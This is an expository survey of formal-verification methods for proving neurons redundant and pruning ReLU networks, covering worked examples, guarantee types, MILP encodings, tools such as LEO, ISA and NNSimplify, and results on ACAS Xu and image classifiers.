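# Formal proofs of redundancy in neural networks, and whether they make models smaller and easier to audit

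## Redundant neurons and what can be proved about them

A neuron in a trained neural network is redundant if removing it leaves the network's output unchanged, or changes it by no more than a set tolerance. Lahav and Katz (2021), in *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, trace such neurons to engineers choosing the number and size of layers by rules of thumb before training, which often makes the network larger than the task needs. Researchers have pruned trained networks, or cut parts out of them, since the 1990s, but they have mostly chosen the parts by rough measures of importance and then checked the result on test data. In about 2019, a few groups began to use formal verification for pruning. A verifier is a program that proves a statement about a network for every input in a stated set, or returns an input for which it is false. With a verifier, an engineer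 can remove a neuron and prove how the smaller network relates to the original. The smaller network needs less memory and energy. It may also be easier to audit, because there are fewer parts to check for faults, but that is much less certain.

### A small network with two neurons too many

The networks in this literature consist of layers, the first of which holds the input numbers. Each neuron in a hidden layer (any layer between input and output) takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and adds a constant, its bias. The result is the neuron's pre-activation. The neuron then applies an activation function, here nearly always the ReLU, max(0, x), which turns negative pre-activations into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output layer takes one more weighted sum. Training sets the weights and biases, and they stay fixed afterwards, so the finished network is a mathematical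 function whose properties can be proved.

Most of the proofs hold only for a specified set of inputs, called the input domain. *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam, 2020) uses images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels whose values lie between 0 and 1. Its domain is every possible combination of those values, so the proof has to cover all of them, although almost all look like static that no scanner would ever produce.

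This example network is small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and one hidden layer of four ReLU neurons, h1 to h4. Its output is y = h1 + 5h2 + h3 + h4.

| Neuron | Pre-activation | Range on the domain | Weight in y |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | x1 + x2 | 0 to 2 | 1 |
| h2 | −x1 − x2 − 1 | −3 to −1 | 5 |
| h3 | x1 − x2 | −1 to 1 | 1 |
| h4 | 2x1 − 2x2 | −2 to 2 | 1 |

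The pre-activation of h2 is at most −1, so h2 is 0 for every input in the domain. The pre-activation of h4 is always twice that of h3. Doubling a number does not change its sign, so ReLU(2z) = 2 ReLU(z), and h4 = 2h3. Substituting these values into the output gives y = h1 + 0 + h3 + 2h3 = h1 + 3h3, so the reduced network has two hidden neurons instead of four. At the input (1, 0), for instance, the original network computes 1 + 0 + 1 + 2 = 4 and the reduced network computes 1 + 3 = 4.

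### What heuristic pruning leaves unproved

The most widely used heuristic removes the weights with the smallest absolute values. It would do badly on this network because the 5 attached to h2 is the largest weight and would be removed last, although h2 contributes nothing. Gokulanathan, Feldsher and colleagues (2019), in *Simplifying Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, give a similar case in which all the weights have the same absolute value. Ranking by size cannot distinguish between them, yet one neuron is always 0 because it computes the difference of two equal values.

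Leaving a useless neuron in a network only wastes space, but removing a useful one changes the function the network computes. Engineers usually retrain the remaining network to recover the lost accuracy, which changes the function again. They then justify the pruned network by its average score on a test set. As Lahav and Katz point out, it can still give very different results from the original on particular inputs.

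Pruning can affect some classes more than the change in average accuracy suggests. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 image classifiers at each of several levels of pruning on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With half the weights removed, mean accuracy fell from 76.68% to 75.87%, a loss many engineers would accept. But in 170 classes the change differed significantly from the overall one. Some of these classes gained relative to the average and others lost, and the losses were larger. With 90% of the weights removed, accuracy was 72.60%, the number of such classes was 637, and the most common prediction across the 30 models changed on 10.27% of the test images. Some of those images are poor tests of accuracy, since human participants judged the official label wrong or inadequate for about 20% of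 a sample of them, compared with 9% of other images, but most have usable labels.

Language models behave in much the same way. In *As easy as PIE*, Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) applied eight pruning methods to two kinds of text classifier and found that most of the loss in accuracy occurs on texts where the pruned and unpruned models disagree. This is nearly true by definition, since a model can hardly lose accuracy where its predictions stay the same. It is more informative that these texts tend to be longer and use harder words, and that many are among the examples that most influence what the model learns.

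Pruning can lower a model's average error while raising it for one group of users. In *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026) removed the top two of 32 layers from the audio part of a speech recogniser. The overall word error rate fell from 21.6% to 21.1%, but the rate for Black speakers, which was already the highest, rose from 27.2% to 28.1%. Removing eight layers widened the gap between Black and Asian speakers from 13.5 to 24.5 percentage points. In a second set of recordings, the gaps between accents persisted but did not clearly widen, so the effect depends on the data.

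Some of the harm from pruning comes from removing the same share of weights from every layer. In *Input-Layer Starvation*, Biswas (2026) removed 80% of the weights in each layer of a network-attack detector. Accuracy fell by 16 points, but the average per-class F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, fell by half, from 0.542 to 0.271, and performance became materially worse on 17 of the 34 traffic classes. The cause was the first layer, which had only 192 weights and kept 38. Leaving that layer unpruned cut the drop in F1 to 0.013. Better heuristics can therefore avoid much of the damage, but they give no guarantee. Biswas could find the fault only by measuring each class on test records, and this would have missed a fault on inputs absent from those records.

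### Why testing can refute redundancy but never prove it

To get a proof, an engineer gives a verifier a query with an input condition and an output condition. The verifier searches for an input that meets the first and leads the network to meet the second. If it finds one, it returns SAT (satisfiable) and the input. If it proves that none exists, it returns UNSAT. The engineer therefore writes the query to describe a counterexample to the property she wants to prove, and UNSAT means that the property holds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) follows this convention for every problem in the field's annual contest.

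For the neuron h2 in the example, the input condition is that x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1, and the output condition is h2 > 0. The answer is UNSAT. The same query about h3 returns SAT, with (1, 0) as one possible witness. To compare two whole networks, the engineer gives both the same input and makes the output condition "the outputs differ". As *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2022) sets out, UNSAT then proves the networks equivalent. SAT comes with an input for which their outputs differ.

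Both kinds of query were awkward to write until recently. The first version of VNN-LIB, the field's standard query language, could refer only to the inputs and outputs of a single network, so comparing two networks meant first merging them into one file. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) present a version in which a query can name hidden neurons and several networks. They also point out that many verifiers treat a network as a function on exact real numbers, while the deployed network uses rounded floating-point arithmetic, so a proof about the first does not strictly carry over to the second. In the new version, anyone writing a query must explicitly allow the real-number reading.

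Running the network on many inputs takes far less computation than a query, and one input that switches a neuron on is enough to show that the neuron is not always 0. But a neuron that is 0 on every tested input may still be positive on others. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation is x1 + x2 − 1.99. It is positive only in a triangle at one corner of the domain, which covers 1/20,000 of the area. A test with 20,000 random inputs has about a 37% chance of missing that triangle, in which case the neuron would look dead.

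This happens in real networks. Gokulanathan and colleagues ran 20,000 random inputs through each of 45 small aircraft collision-avoidance networks and ruled out every neuron that ever gave a non-zero value. Of 13,500 hidden neurons, 1,069 remained as candidates for removal. The verifier found an input that activated the neuron for 15 of these and returned UNSAT for 535. It reached the four-hour limit on the other 519, which stayed in their networks.

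Each of the 535 UNSAT answers proves that a neuron stays below 0.01, which is slightly weaker than proving that it is always 0. The verifier could not accept the condition "not equal to 0", so the team used "at least 0.01" instead. They tried several thresholds on one network, and the choice made almost no difference to which neurons they removed, so the weaker guarantee is probably harmless here.

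A SAT answer is easier for an outsider to check than an UNSAT answer, because anyone can run the returned input through the network and see whether it produces the violation. Ladner and colleagues rely on this when competing tools disagree. The tool that reports a violation must produce an input, which the organisers then run. An UNSAT answer has no single input to try, so a sceptic has to trust the verifier or ask for a checkable record of its proof.

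### Four guarantees, from strongest to weakest

The strongest guarantee is that the reduced network f′ is equivalent to the original network f on all inputs, meaning f(x) = f′(x) for every real-valued input x. Merging h4 into h3 gives the network y = h1 + 5h2 + 3h3, which meets this standard because ReLU(2z) = 2 ReLU(z) for every z.

Equivalence on a domain requires f(x) = f′(x) only for inputs in that domain. Removing h2 is a reduction of this kind. Serra and colleagues call this local equivalence and note that it loses nothing in practice if the domain contains every input the application can produce, because the two networks then have the same accuracy on any test. A narrower domain makes more neurons redundant, but the guarantee then covers fewer inputs.

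A bounded-error reduction may change the output by at most a stated amount ε anywhere in the domain. In the example, one could also delete h3 and keep only y = h1. The output then falls short by 3h3, which is at most 3. The worst case is (1, 0), where the original network gives 4 and the reduced network gives 1. When a network has several outputs, the bound also needs a measure of distance. Eleftheriadis and colleagues list the sum of the differences, the Euclidean distance and the largest single difference. They also observe that after two successive reductions, each within ε of the network before it, the final network may be as much as 2ε from the original. Proving such a bound is computationally hard (coNP-complete, according to *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021)).

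The weakest of the four, label-preserving reduction, applies to classifiers, which compute a score for each class and pick the class with the highest score. It may change the scores but never the winning class on the domain. If the example network has a second output with the score 2x2, the original network picks y exactly when x1 is greater than x2. Deleting h3 leaves y = x1 + x2 on the domain, which is greater than 2x2 under the same condition, though the lead of y shrinks to a quarter of what it was.

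The error bound of 3 could not have shown this, because the two scores differ by less than 3 on most of the domain. Neither bounded error nor label preservation implies the other. If no score moves by more than ε, the label stays the same wherever the highest score leads by more than 2ε, but it may change elsewhere. A label-preserving reduction puts no limit on how far the scores move, which matters to anyone who reads them as degrees of confidence.

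All four cover every input in question, and the same definitions apply to a network already pruned by a heuristic. *SimCert* (2026) instead offers a statistical guarantee, which replaces "every input" with an error bound on part of the domain and a stated confidence level. It reasonably argues that a plain SAT answer does not distinguish a compressed network that violates a strict bound on 0.5% of inputs from one that violates it on 10%. But a confidence level gives little assurance to an auditor worried about one rare and dangerous input.

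### Outside the domain

The reduced network y = h1 + 3h3 exactly equals the original for inputs between 0 and 1, but not at (−1, −1). There, h1, h3 and h4 are all 0, but the pre-activation of h2 is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so h2 switches on and the original outputs 5, while the reduced network outputs 0.

This example is small enough to work out exactly where the two networks agree. They match wherever x1 + x2 is at least −1, a much larger region than the proof guaranteed. When x1 + x2 is below −1, they differ by 5(−x1 − x2 − 1), which grows without limit and is 95 at (−10, −10). A user could not detect this difference from the reduced network's output alone, because the neuron that would have responded has been removed.

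An ordinary input can cause this. Some image pipelines scale pixel values to between −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, and in those pipelines (−1, −1) is two black pixels. Anyone who deploys a network reduced on a domain needs to store the domain with it and reject inputs outside that domain. These precautions are unnecessary for the merger of h4 into h3.

### ACAS Xu, the recurring test case

The 45 networks that Gokulanathan and colleagues simplified come from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Much of the research on provable reduction uses these networks. The system was originally a table of scores for possible manoeuvres, which was too large for current avionics. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) trained neural networks to approximate the table in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. According to Katz, Barrett and colleagues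 (2017), in *Reluplex*, the table takes over 2 GB of memory, and the networks that can replace it take less than 3 MB.

Each network has 5 inputs, 6 hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons and 5 outputs. The inputs are the distance and angle to the other aircraft (the intruder), its heading relative to one's own, and the two speeds. The time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and the previous advice determine which of the 45 networks to use. The outputs are scores for five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, where a weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3. The lowest score determines the advice, so a label-preserving reduction of these networks has to preserve which score is lowest.

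These networks appeal to verification researchers because they are small, each of the five inputs has a natural range, and an error could cause a collision. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues note that such tests cannot prove that a continuous function has no faults between the tested points. The networks were still among the benchmarks in the 2026 competition. They are a favorable test for size reduction because 300 hidden neurons is tiny by current standards. However, the designers had already tried to keep the networks small, which makes the test harder because there should be less to remove.

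A reduced network that is proved equivalent to the original keeps whatever faults the original has. For ACAS Xu these may be considerable. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compared five of the 45 networks with the table they approximate. The networks agreed with the table on 92% to 98.5% of the states where its advice is "clear of conflict", but on only 57% to 70% of the states where it calls for a turn. Julian and colleagues had found that their networks did as well as the table in simulated flights. Both findings can be right, since a different turn may still avoid the other aircraft. But an exact reduction of one of these networks would reproduce all its disagreements with the table.

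## Removing neurons that never switch between on and off

A ReLU neuron is stable if it stays in one state over the whole input domain. A stably inactive neuron never has a positive pre-activation, so it always outputs 0. A stably active neuron never has a negative pre-activation, so its output always equals its pre-activation. In the small network with output h1 + 5h2 + h3 + h4, h1 is stably active because its pre-activation runs from 0 to 2, and h2 is stably inactive because its pre-activation runs from −3 to −1. h3 and h4 are unstable because each is on for some inputs and off for others.

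Within the domain, a stable neuron contributes either nothing or a weighted sum of its inputs, and the neurons around it can often compute that sum instead. The algebra is short, and nearly all the computing time goes into proving that the neuron is stable.

### Deleting, merging and folding

A stably inactive neuron always outputs 0, so it adds 0 to the input of every neuron in the next layer. An engineer can therefore delete it, along with every weight into and out of it, without changing the rest of the network. A neuron whose incoming weights are all 0 has a constant output. The engineer can delete it too if she multiplies that constant by each outgoing weight and adds each product to the bias of the neuron that weight leads to.

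A stably active neuron does affect the next layer, so she can remove it only if other neurons can supply the same contribution. They can if its incoming weights are a linear combination of theirs. Write wᵢ for the incoming weights of neuron i, bᵢ for its bias and x for the values from the previous layer. Because the neuron is stably active, its output is simply hᵢ = wᵢ·x + bᵢ. Suppose that wᵢ = Σ αₖwₖ, where the sum runs over other stably active neurons in the same layer. For each of these, wₖ·x = hₖ − bₖ, so

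hᵢ = Σ αₖ(hₖ − bₖ) + bᵢ = Σ αₖhₖ + (bᵢ − Σ αₖbₖ).

If a neuron in the next layer has weight v on hᵢ, adding vαₖ to its weight on each hₖ and v(bᵢ − Σ αₖbₖ) to its bias replaces the contribution of hᵢ. Once this is done for every next-layer neuron that uses hᵢ, neuron i can be removed.

For example, take three neurons p = x1 + 1, q = x2 + 2 and r = x1 + x2 + 5, with inputs between 0 and 1 and the output y = p + q + 2r. All three are always positive. The weights of r are the sum of the weights of p and q, so both values of α are 1 and the bias term is 5 − (1 + 2) = 2. This gives r = p + q + 2, so y = 3p + 3q + 4. At (0, 0), the original network gives 1 + 2 + 10 = 13 and the merged one gives 3 + 6 + 4 = 13.

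This merging rule comes from LEO (Lossless Expressiveness Optimization), which Serra and colleagues published in 2020. The pseudocode in their paper has a misprint, bᵢ + Σ αₖbₖ, where the proof has a minus sign, so implementations should follow the proof. With the plus sign, the bias term in the example would be 8 instead of 2, and the output would be too high by 12 for every input. The misprint cannot have affected the compression they reported, because every neuron LEO removed in their experiments was stably inactive.

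The lack of merges is not surprising. Trained weight vectors are almost never exactly linearly dependent by accident, and they have to be dependent only if there are more vectors than dimensions. In the widest and most strongly regularised networks of that study, the second layer had about 58 stably active neurons, which took input from about 63 surviving neurons in the first layer, so their weight vectors did not have to be dependent.

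If every remaining neuron in a layer is stably active, the engineer can remove the whole layer. The layer computes h = Wx + b, and the pre-activations of the next layer are Vh + c. Substituting gives (VW)x + (Vb + c), so the next layer can take x directly as input, with weights VW and biases Vb + c. Serra and colleagues call this folding. If every neuron in some layer is stably inactive, no information about the input gets past that layer, so the network computes a constant.

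Folding removes neurons but does not always save memory. Dobler and Lemmerich (2025), in *Linearity-based neural network compression*, count the parameters for the case in which only some neurons of a layer are always on and shortcut connections replace them. Removing a neuron saves its bias and one weight for each neuron in the two adjacent layers, but the shortcut adds a weight for every pair of neurons between those layers. If the adjacent layers have 100 neurons each, the shortcut adds 10,000 weights and each removed neuron saves 201 parameters, so folding reduces the total only if at least 50 neurons are always on. Folding away a bottleneck of ten neurons between the same two layers would replace 2,010 parameters with 10,000.

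Neurons whose weights, bias and inputs are all non-negative can never switch off. If a group of them feeds K outputs, K + 1 ReLU neurons can replace the whole group exactly, without a shortcut, however large it is. Let cⱼ(x) be the group's total contribution to output j. Choose a weighted sum s(x) of the inputs with coefficients large enough that neither s nor any s + cⱼ has a negative coefficient. These K + 1 sums are never negative for non-negative inputs, so ReLU neurons compute them exactly, and subtracting s from s + cⱼ recovers cⱼ. For a classifier with ten classes, 11 neurons are enough.

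### One query per neuron

NNSimplify, the tool that Gokulanathan and colleagues tried on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, looks only for stably inactive neurons. For each neuron that stayed at 0 in the random tests, it cuts the network off at that neuron and makes the neuron the only output. It then uses Marabou, a general-purpose verifier, to search for an input that brings this output to 0.01 or more. Later layers cannot influence the neuron, so removing them doesn't affect the result and makes the queries about early layers much smaller. The queries are independent, so they can run on separate machines. Finally, the tool deletes the neurons for which Marabou proved that no such input exists (UNSAT), along with any others that no longer feed into anything.

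Gokulanathan and colleagues used the 535 UNSAT answers to remove 4% of all hidden neurons. Most networks lost between 11 and 15 of their 300 hidden neurons, and the most any network lost was 29, or about 10%. The 519 queries that timed out used more than 2,000 hours of computing. Since 97% of the queries that finished gave UNSAT, many of the undecided neurons are probably removable too, although queries that time out may well differ from those that finish. Removing all the undecided neurons would raise the total share removed to about 8%.

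The queries prove only that a deleted neuron's output was below 0.01, so it could still have added up to 0.01 times its outgoing weight to each neuron it fed. Gokulanathan and colleagues call the smaller networks completely equivalent to the originals, which is slightly more than their queries prove. On ACAS Xu, Lahav and Katz later also removed neurons that do switch.

### Encoding a ReLU for an optimisation solver

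LEO and its successor prove stability with mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which is optimisation with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A ReLU is not linear, but one extra variable that must be 0 or 1 is enough to describe it. For a neuron with pre-activation g and output h, the constraints are:

- g = w·x + b
- g = h − s
- 0 ≤ h ≤ Uz
- 0 ≤ s ≤ −L(1 − z)
- z is 0 or 1

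The variable z is the neuron's switch, and s is the size of the negative part that the ReLU discards. The constants L and U are lower and upper bounds on g, with L < 0 < U. If z is 1, the fourth constraint forces s to be 0, so h equals g, which is possible only if g is not negative. If z is 0, the third constraint forces h to be 0, so s equals −g, which is possible only if g is not positive. For h3, whose pre-activation is x1 − x2, the input (0.2, 0.7) gives g = −0.5, and the only solution is z = 0, h = 0 and s = 0.5.

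To describe a whole network, the engineer writes these constraints for every neuron, uses each layer's outputs as the next layer's inputs, and adds the limits on the network's input. She can then use the solver to find the largest and smallest possible pre-activation of a given neuron. The neuron is stably inactive if the largest is at most 0 and stably active if the smallest is at least 0.

The switches make this slow to compute, since n neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations of settings. Faster methods avoid the switches but prove less. Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026) use two of them in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*. Interval arithmetic passes a range of possible values from layer to layer, without accounting for how the neurons' values depend on each other. The linear relaxation keeps all the constraints but lets z take any value between 0 and 1.

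Interval arithmetic, the linear relaxation and the full MILP give different upper bounds for a neuron in a second hidden layer of the small example network. Let its pre-activation be 2h3 − h4 − 0.5. Because h4 is always twice h3, this is −0.5 for every input, so the neuron is stably inactive. Interval arithmetic uses only the ranges of h3 (0 to 1) and h4 (0 to 2), which give an upper bound of 1.5. The linear relaxation also accounts, loosely, for both neurons depending on the same input, which lowers the bound to 0.5. Only the full MILP finds the true maximum of −0.5 and so proves that the neuron is stably inactive.

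Dobler and Lemmerich tried a test that needs even less computation. From the second hidden layer onwards, a neuron's inputs are ReLU outputs and cannot be negative, so a neuron with no negative weight or bias must be stably active. They found no such neuron in 61 trained networks. Eighteen neurons had no negative weight or bias, but all of them were in the first hidden layer, where inputs may be negative. The test is much stricter than necessary. For inputs between 0 and 1, x1 − x2 + 2 is always at least 1, but a neuron that computes it fails the test because one weight is negative.

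### From two problems per neuron to one search

LEO works through the network layer by layer and poses up to two optimization problems for each neuron, to find its largest and smallest pre-activations. It need not solve either completely. When looking for the largest, for example, it can stop once it proves an upper bound below 0, which shows that the neuron is stably inactive, or finds an input with a positive pre-activation, which rules that out. Even so, LEO took about half a minute on a network with two hidden layers of 25 neurons and six to eight minutes on one with two layers of 100.

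Most of these problems are nearly identical, and many are unnecessary. Proving that a neuron is stable requires an exhaustive search, but two inputs can prove that it is unstable, one that switches it on and one that switches it off. Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, used this asymmetry to settle every neuron in a single optimisation. Their algorithm, ISA (Identifying Stable Activations), works as follows:

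1. Run the training data through the network. List the neurons that were never on and the neurons that were never off.
2. Give the solver the MILP encoding of the whole network. Ask for an input that maximises the number of listed neurons in a state not yet seen.
3. Whenever the solver finds an input that shows a new state, strike the neurons concerned off their lists and continue.
4. Stop when the solver proves that the maximum is 0. Every neuron still listed as never on is stably inactive, and every neuron still listed as never off is stably active.

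Each successful round removes at least one neuron from the lists, so a network with N neurons needs at most N + 1 rounds. In practice, all the rounds take place within one run of the solver, because ISA updates the lists as the solver works. ISA also gets candidate inputs with almost no extra computation, because the solver routinely computes solutions to the linear relaxation. The neuron values in these solutions may be impossible, but the inputs are valid. ISA runs each input through the real network and checks whether it can remove any more neurons from the lists.

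Suppose the only training input for the four-neuron example is (1, 0), which switches h1, h3 and h4 on and leaves h2 off. The solver then looks for an input that turns h2 on or any of the others off, and the best answer is (0, 0). The pre-activations of h1, h3 and h4 are all exactly 0 there, and the encoding allows z = 0 for each, so ISA removes all three from the list. In the next round, the solver proves that no input turns h2 on. ISA therefore reports h2 as stably inactive and treats h1 as unstable, although h1's pre-activation only touches 0 at one corner and h1 is stably active by definition. This error is harmless because a neuron wrongly treated as unstable stays in the network.

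A companion algorithm, LEO++, then carries out the deletions, merges and folds once per layer instead of once per neuron. Its pseudocode has the correct minus sign. LEO++ also handles batch normalisation, a common step that rescales the values inside a network. After training, the rescaling uses fixed constants, so it only shifts and stretches the ranges in the encoding.

Serra and colleagues compared ISA with LEO on three standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes). ISA's median speed-up over LEO was 83 times on MNIST, 183 times on CIFAR-10 and 137 times on CIFAR-100. On MNIST, the speed-up grew with network width, from 77 times for two layers of 100 neurons to 193 times for two layers of 400. Running the training data first made ISA about three times as fast. For some settings with five layers of 100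 neurons, three of the five MNIST runs still reached the three-hour limit.

### Why training decides how much the proofs can remove

LEO removed nothing from 93 MNIST networks trained in the ordinary way. It found removable neurons only in networks trained with ℓ1 regularisation, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights. ISA and LEO++ gave the same result for classifiers on all three image collections.

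The size of the domain explains this. A neuron in the first layer of a digit classifier has 784 incoming weights, and each pixel can vary independently between 0 and 1. If half the weights are 0.02 and half are −0.02, some image in the domain raises the pre-activation to 7.84 above the bias and another lowers it to 7.84 below. Unless the bias is larger than 7.84 in magnitude, the neuron switches somewhere in the domain, even if no real digit makes it switch. With ℓ1 regularisation, the weights of many neurons shrink until they are orders of magnitude smaller than the bias. The sign of the bias then determines the neuron's state for every possible image.

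Each MNIST result below is the average of the runs that finished, out of five per setting. "2 × 400" means two hidden layers of 400 neurons each.

| Network | ℓ1 weight | Accuracy | Neurons removed | Connections removed | Time to find stable neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 100 | 0 | 97.92% | 0% | 0% | 3 s |
| 2 × 100 | 0.0002 | 97.91% | 18% | 31% | 4 s |
| 2 × 400 | 0 | 98.10% | 0% | 0% | 15 s |
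| 2 × 400 | 0.000125 | 98.05% | 18% | 32% | 50 s |
| 2 × 800 | 0 | 98.21% | 0% | 0% | 38 s |
| 2 × 800 | 0.000075 | 98.23% | 12% | 22% | 1,300 s |
| 5 × 100 | 0 | 98.06% | 0% | 0% | 2,000 s |
| 5 × 100 | 0.0002 | 98.1% | 18% | 32% | 3,000 s |

Serra and colleagues summarise such results as removing about 20% of neurons and 40% of connections with no loss of accuracy. Their detailed results support the neuron figure better than the connection figure. At equal accuracy, the share of connections removed is closer to 30%, and it reaches 40% only with stronger regularisation, which lowers accuracy by about 0.3 points. Similarly, their figure of 56% of connections on CIFAR-10 comes from networks with a mean accuracy of 53.6%, compared with 54.3% without regularisation. The largest share removed without any drop in accuracy was 32%.

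More neurons can also be removed as accuracy gets worse. Among MNIST classifiers with two layers of 100 neurons, the heaviest regularisation allowed LEO++ to remove 23% of neurons, but accuracy fell to 97.28%. The most extreme results came from autoencoders, which are networks that learn to reproduce their input. With strong regularisation, LEO++ removed about 90% or more of their neurons, while their error roughly doubled. In a few of them, even the output layer was stable, so the whole network was a linear function on the domain. The proof took one second on average.

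If an engineer only wants a small, accurate network, it is simpler to train a smaller one. After compression, the 2 × 800 network in the table still has about 1,400 hidden neurons and an accuracy of 98.23%. A 2 × 200 network with very light regularisation reached 98.20% with only 400 hidden neurons. Exact compression is more useful when a network already exists and its behaviour has to stay the same, for instance because someone has already tested or approved it. But such a network may well have been trained without ℓ1 regularisation, and then these methods are likely to find little or nothing to remove.

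Some stable neurons also cannot be removed. In the LEO experiments, 77.5% of neurons were stable in the most strongly regularised networks with two layers of 100 neurons, but LEO could remove fewer than half of these stable neurons. The rest were always active and had independent weights, so they had to be kept. They still reduce the computation needed for later proofs, because a MILP needs no switch variable for a neuron already known to be stable.

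Dropout, which turns off random neurons during each training step, makes neurons less likely to be stable. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) compares networks trained with and without dropout on a simple two-variable function, and reports that dropout cut the percentage of stable neurons by about 20% on average. Optimisation problems containing the networks trained with dropout took four to six times as long to solve, and fewer of them could be solved.

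Training can also reward stability directly. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) proposes a penalty on each neuron's distance from stability. If the proved bounds on a pre-activation are L and U, with 0 between them, the distance is the smaller of −L and U. It is 0 for a stable neuron. The penalty is meant to make optimisation problems easier by reducing the number of neurons that can switch, but having more stable neurons should also give LEO++ more candidates for removal.

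### Large weights that do nothing, and shortcuts without proof

Magnitude pruning, which removes the connections with the smallest weights, misses many that these proofs show to be useless. Serra and colleagues ranked the connections that disappear with the stably inactive neurons by absolute value among all the connections in the network. Some were among the largest 1%, so magnitude pruning would keep them until it had removed 99% of the network's connections. When both methods removed the same number of connections, magnitude pruning kept an average of 18% of those that the exact method had proved useless, and instead removed others that had not been proved useless.

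For networks too large for ISA, the same team tried skipping the proof. They ran only the first step and treated every neuron that stayed in one state on the training data as stable. This marked 32% of neurons as stable on MNIST, 41% on CIFAR-10 and 42% on CIFAR-100. On the test images, 1.16%, 0.60% and 1.19% of these neurons switched, respectively.

An error rate of about 1% may be acceptable to someone who only wants a smaller model. But it is a lower limit, because a test set reveals only the switches that its own images cause. Images outside both sets may switch many more neurons, since every neuron in the networks trained without ℓ1 switched somewhere in the domain. As a rough comparison, 2.7% of the NNSimplify candidates that had passed random tests and that the verifier could decide turned out to switch on for some input.

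The shortcut also works on convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at many positions in an image. On LeNet, an early convolutional network, it marked about 11% of neurons as always off on CIFAR-10, even without regularisation. Setting these neurons to 0 left the accuracy unchanged. But because many positions share each weight, the engineer can mask these neurons but not delete their weights.

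Several papers from 2025 and 2026 use the same algebra but give up exactness to remove more neurons. Dobler and Lemmerich found no provably linear neurons, so they replaced neurons that were on for most of their sample data. More than half of their 61 networks kept their accuracy at a quarter of the original size, which they call lossless. But some lost as much as 50 percentage points of accuracy, and a network that keeps its accuracy may still compute a different function.

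Plate and colleagues begin with an exact step, deleting every neuron whose proved upper bound is below 0. They then find neurons in the same state for at least 90% of sampled inputs and shift their biases until they stay in one state for every sampled input. They also merge neurons whose outputs are nearly proportional, and adjust the next layer's biases to cancel the average error. These changes cut the solver's time by 40% to 50% in a model of aviation-fuel production that contained three networks, and the solutions stayed within 1% of the reference. They measured these errors on examples, so the result does not bound the error elsewhere in the domain.

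General-purpose language models can now do some of this work by reading the weights. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 128 compression problems on small networks. It was not allowed to do any training and could run the network at most 50 times per problem. It solved 115, including all 40 in which the answer was determined by the weights alone or by the weights and a stated statistical model. All 13 failures were among the 88 problems graded on real data it had not seen. A pass in that group shows that the smaller network did well enough on the hidden data. An engineer would still have to run a verifier on both networks to establish that they agree across a whole domain.

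## Removing neurons that do switch, and splitting the input domain

Most neurons in a trained network are on for some inputs and off for others, so no proof of stability can remove them. Lahav and Katz remove some of them by replacing the neuron's ReLU with a linear function. The neuron then computes only a weighted sum of earlier values, which the next layer can absorb, as in folding. The replacement is exact for a stable neuron, but for a neuron that switches, any linear function gives the wrong value for some inputs. The engineer then has to prove that the error disappears before the output, that it never changes the predicted class, or that it stays within a limit.

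### Errors that later layers cancel

In the running example, h3 = ReLU(x1 − x2) is on only when x1 is larger than x2. Suppose we add a neuron g = ReLU(x2 − x1), which is on only when x2 is larger, and both feed a single neuron in the next layer, r = ReLU(g − 5h3). When h3 is on, g is 0, so the pre-activation of r is negative and r is 0. Deleting h3 raises that pre-activation to 0, so r is still 0. When h3 is off, deleting it changes nothing. We can therefore delete h3 without changing r, even though h3 switches and has a large weight.

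Lahav and Katz call such a neuron forward-redundant, meaning that replacing its ReLU with a linear function leaves every value in some later layer unchanged for every input in the domain. To prove this, the engineer builds a network with one copy of everything up to the neuron and two copies of the layers after it. One of these two copies receives the neuron's true output, and the other receives the linear substitute. She then uses the verifier to search for an input on which the two copies differ at the chosen layer, usually the output. An UNSAT result proves that the substitution never changes that layer's values.

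This query can be much larger than a stability query, especially for early neurons. An ACAS Xu network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons each. For a neuron in the first layer, the stability query involves only the inputs, but the duplicated query includes about 550 neurons. For a neuron in the sixth layer, the stability query already includes the 250 neurons in earlier layers, and the duplicated query includes about 300.

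The same duplicated network can test whether a change preserves labels. The engineer asks for an input that the two copies classify differently. Lahav and Katz give an example with one input between −1 and 1, which the network puts in class 1 if it is above 0.1. One neuron switches on only when the input is above 0.2, and it only widens class 1's lead. At 0.5, the scores are 1.3 and 0.3 with the neuron and 1.0 and 0.6 without it. Deleting the neuron narrows the lead but never changes the label.

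A proof of this kind fails if even one borderline input changes class, so Lahav and Katz suggest exempting inputs whose two highest scores are nearly equal. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, make this exemption precise by requiring agreement only where the original network's confidence reaches a stated threshold. They consider full agreement over a large domain typically impossible to prove for a pruned network, because pruning invariably changes its behaviour somewhere.

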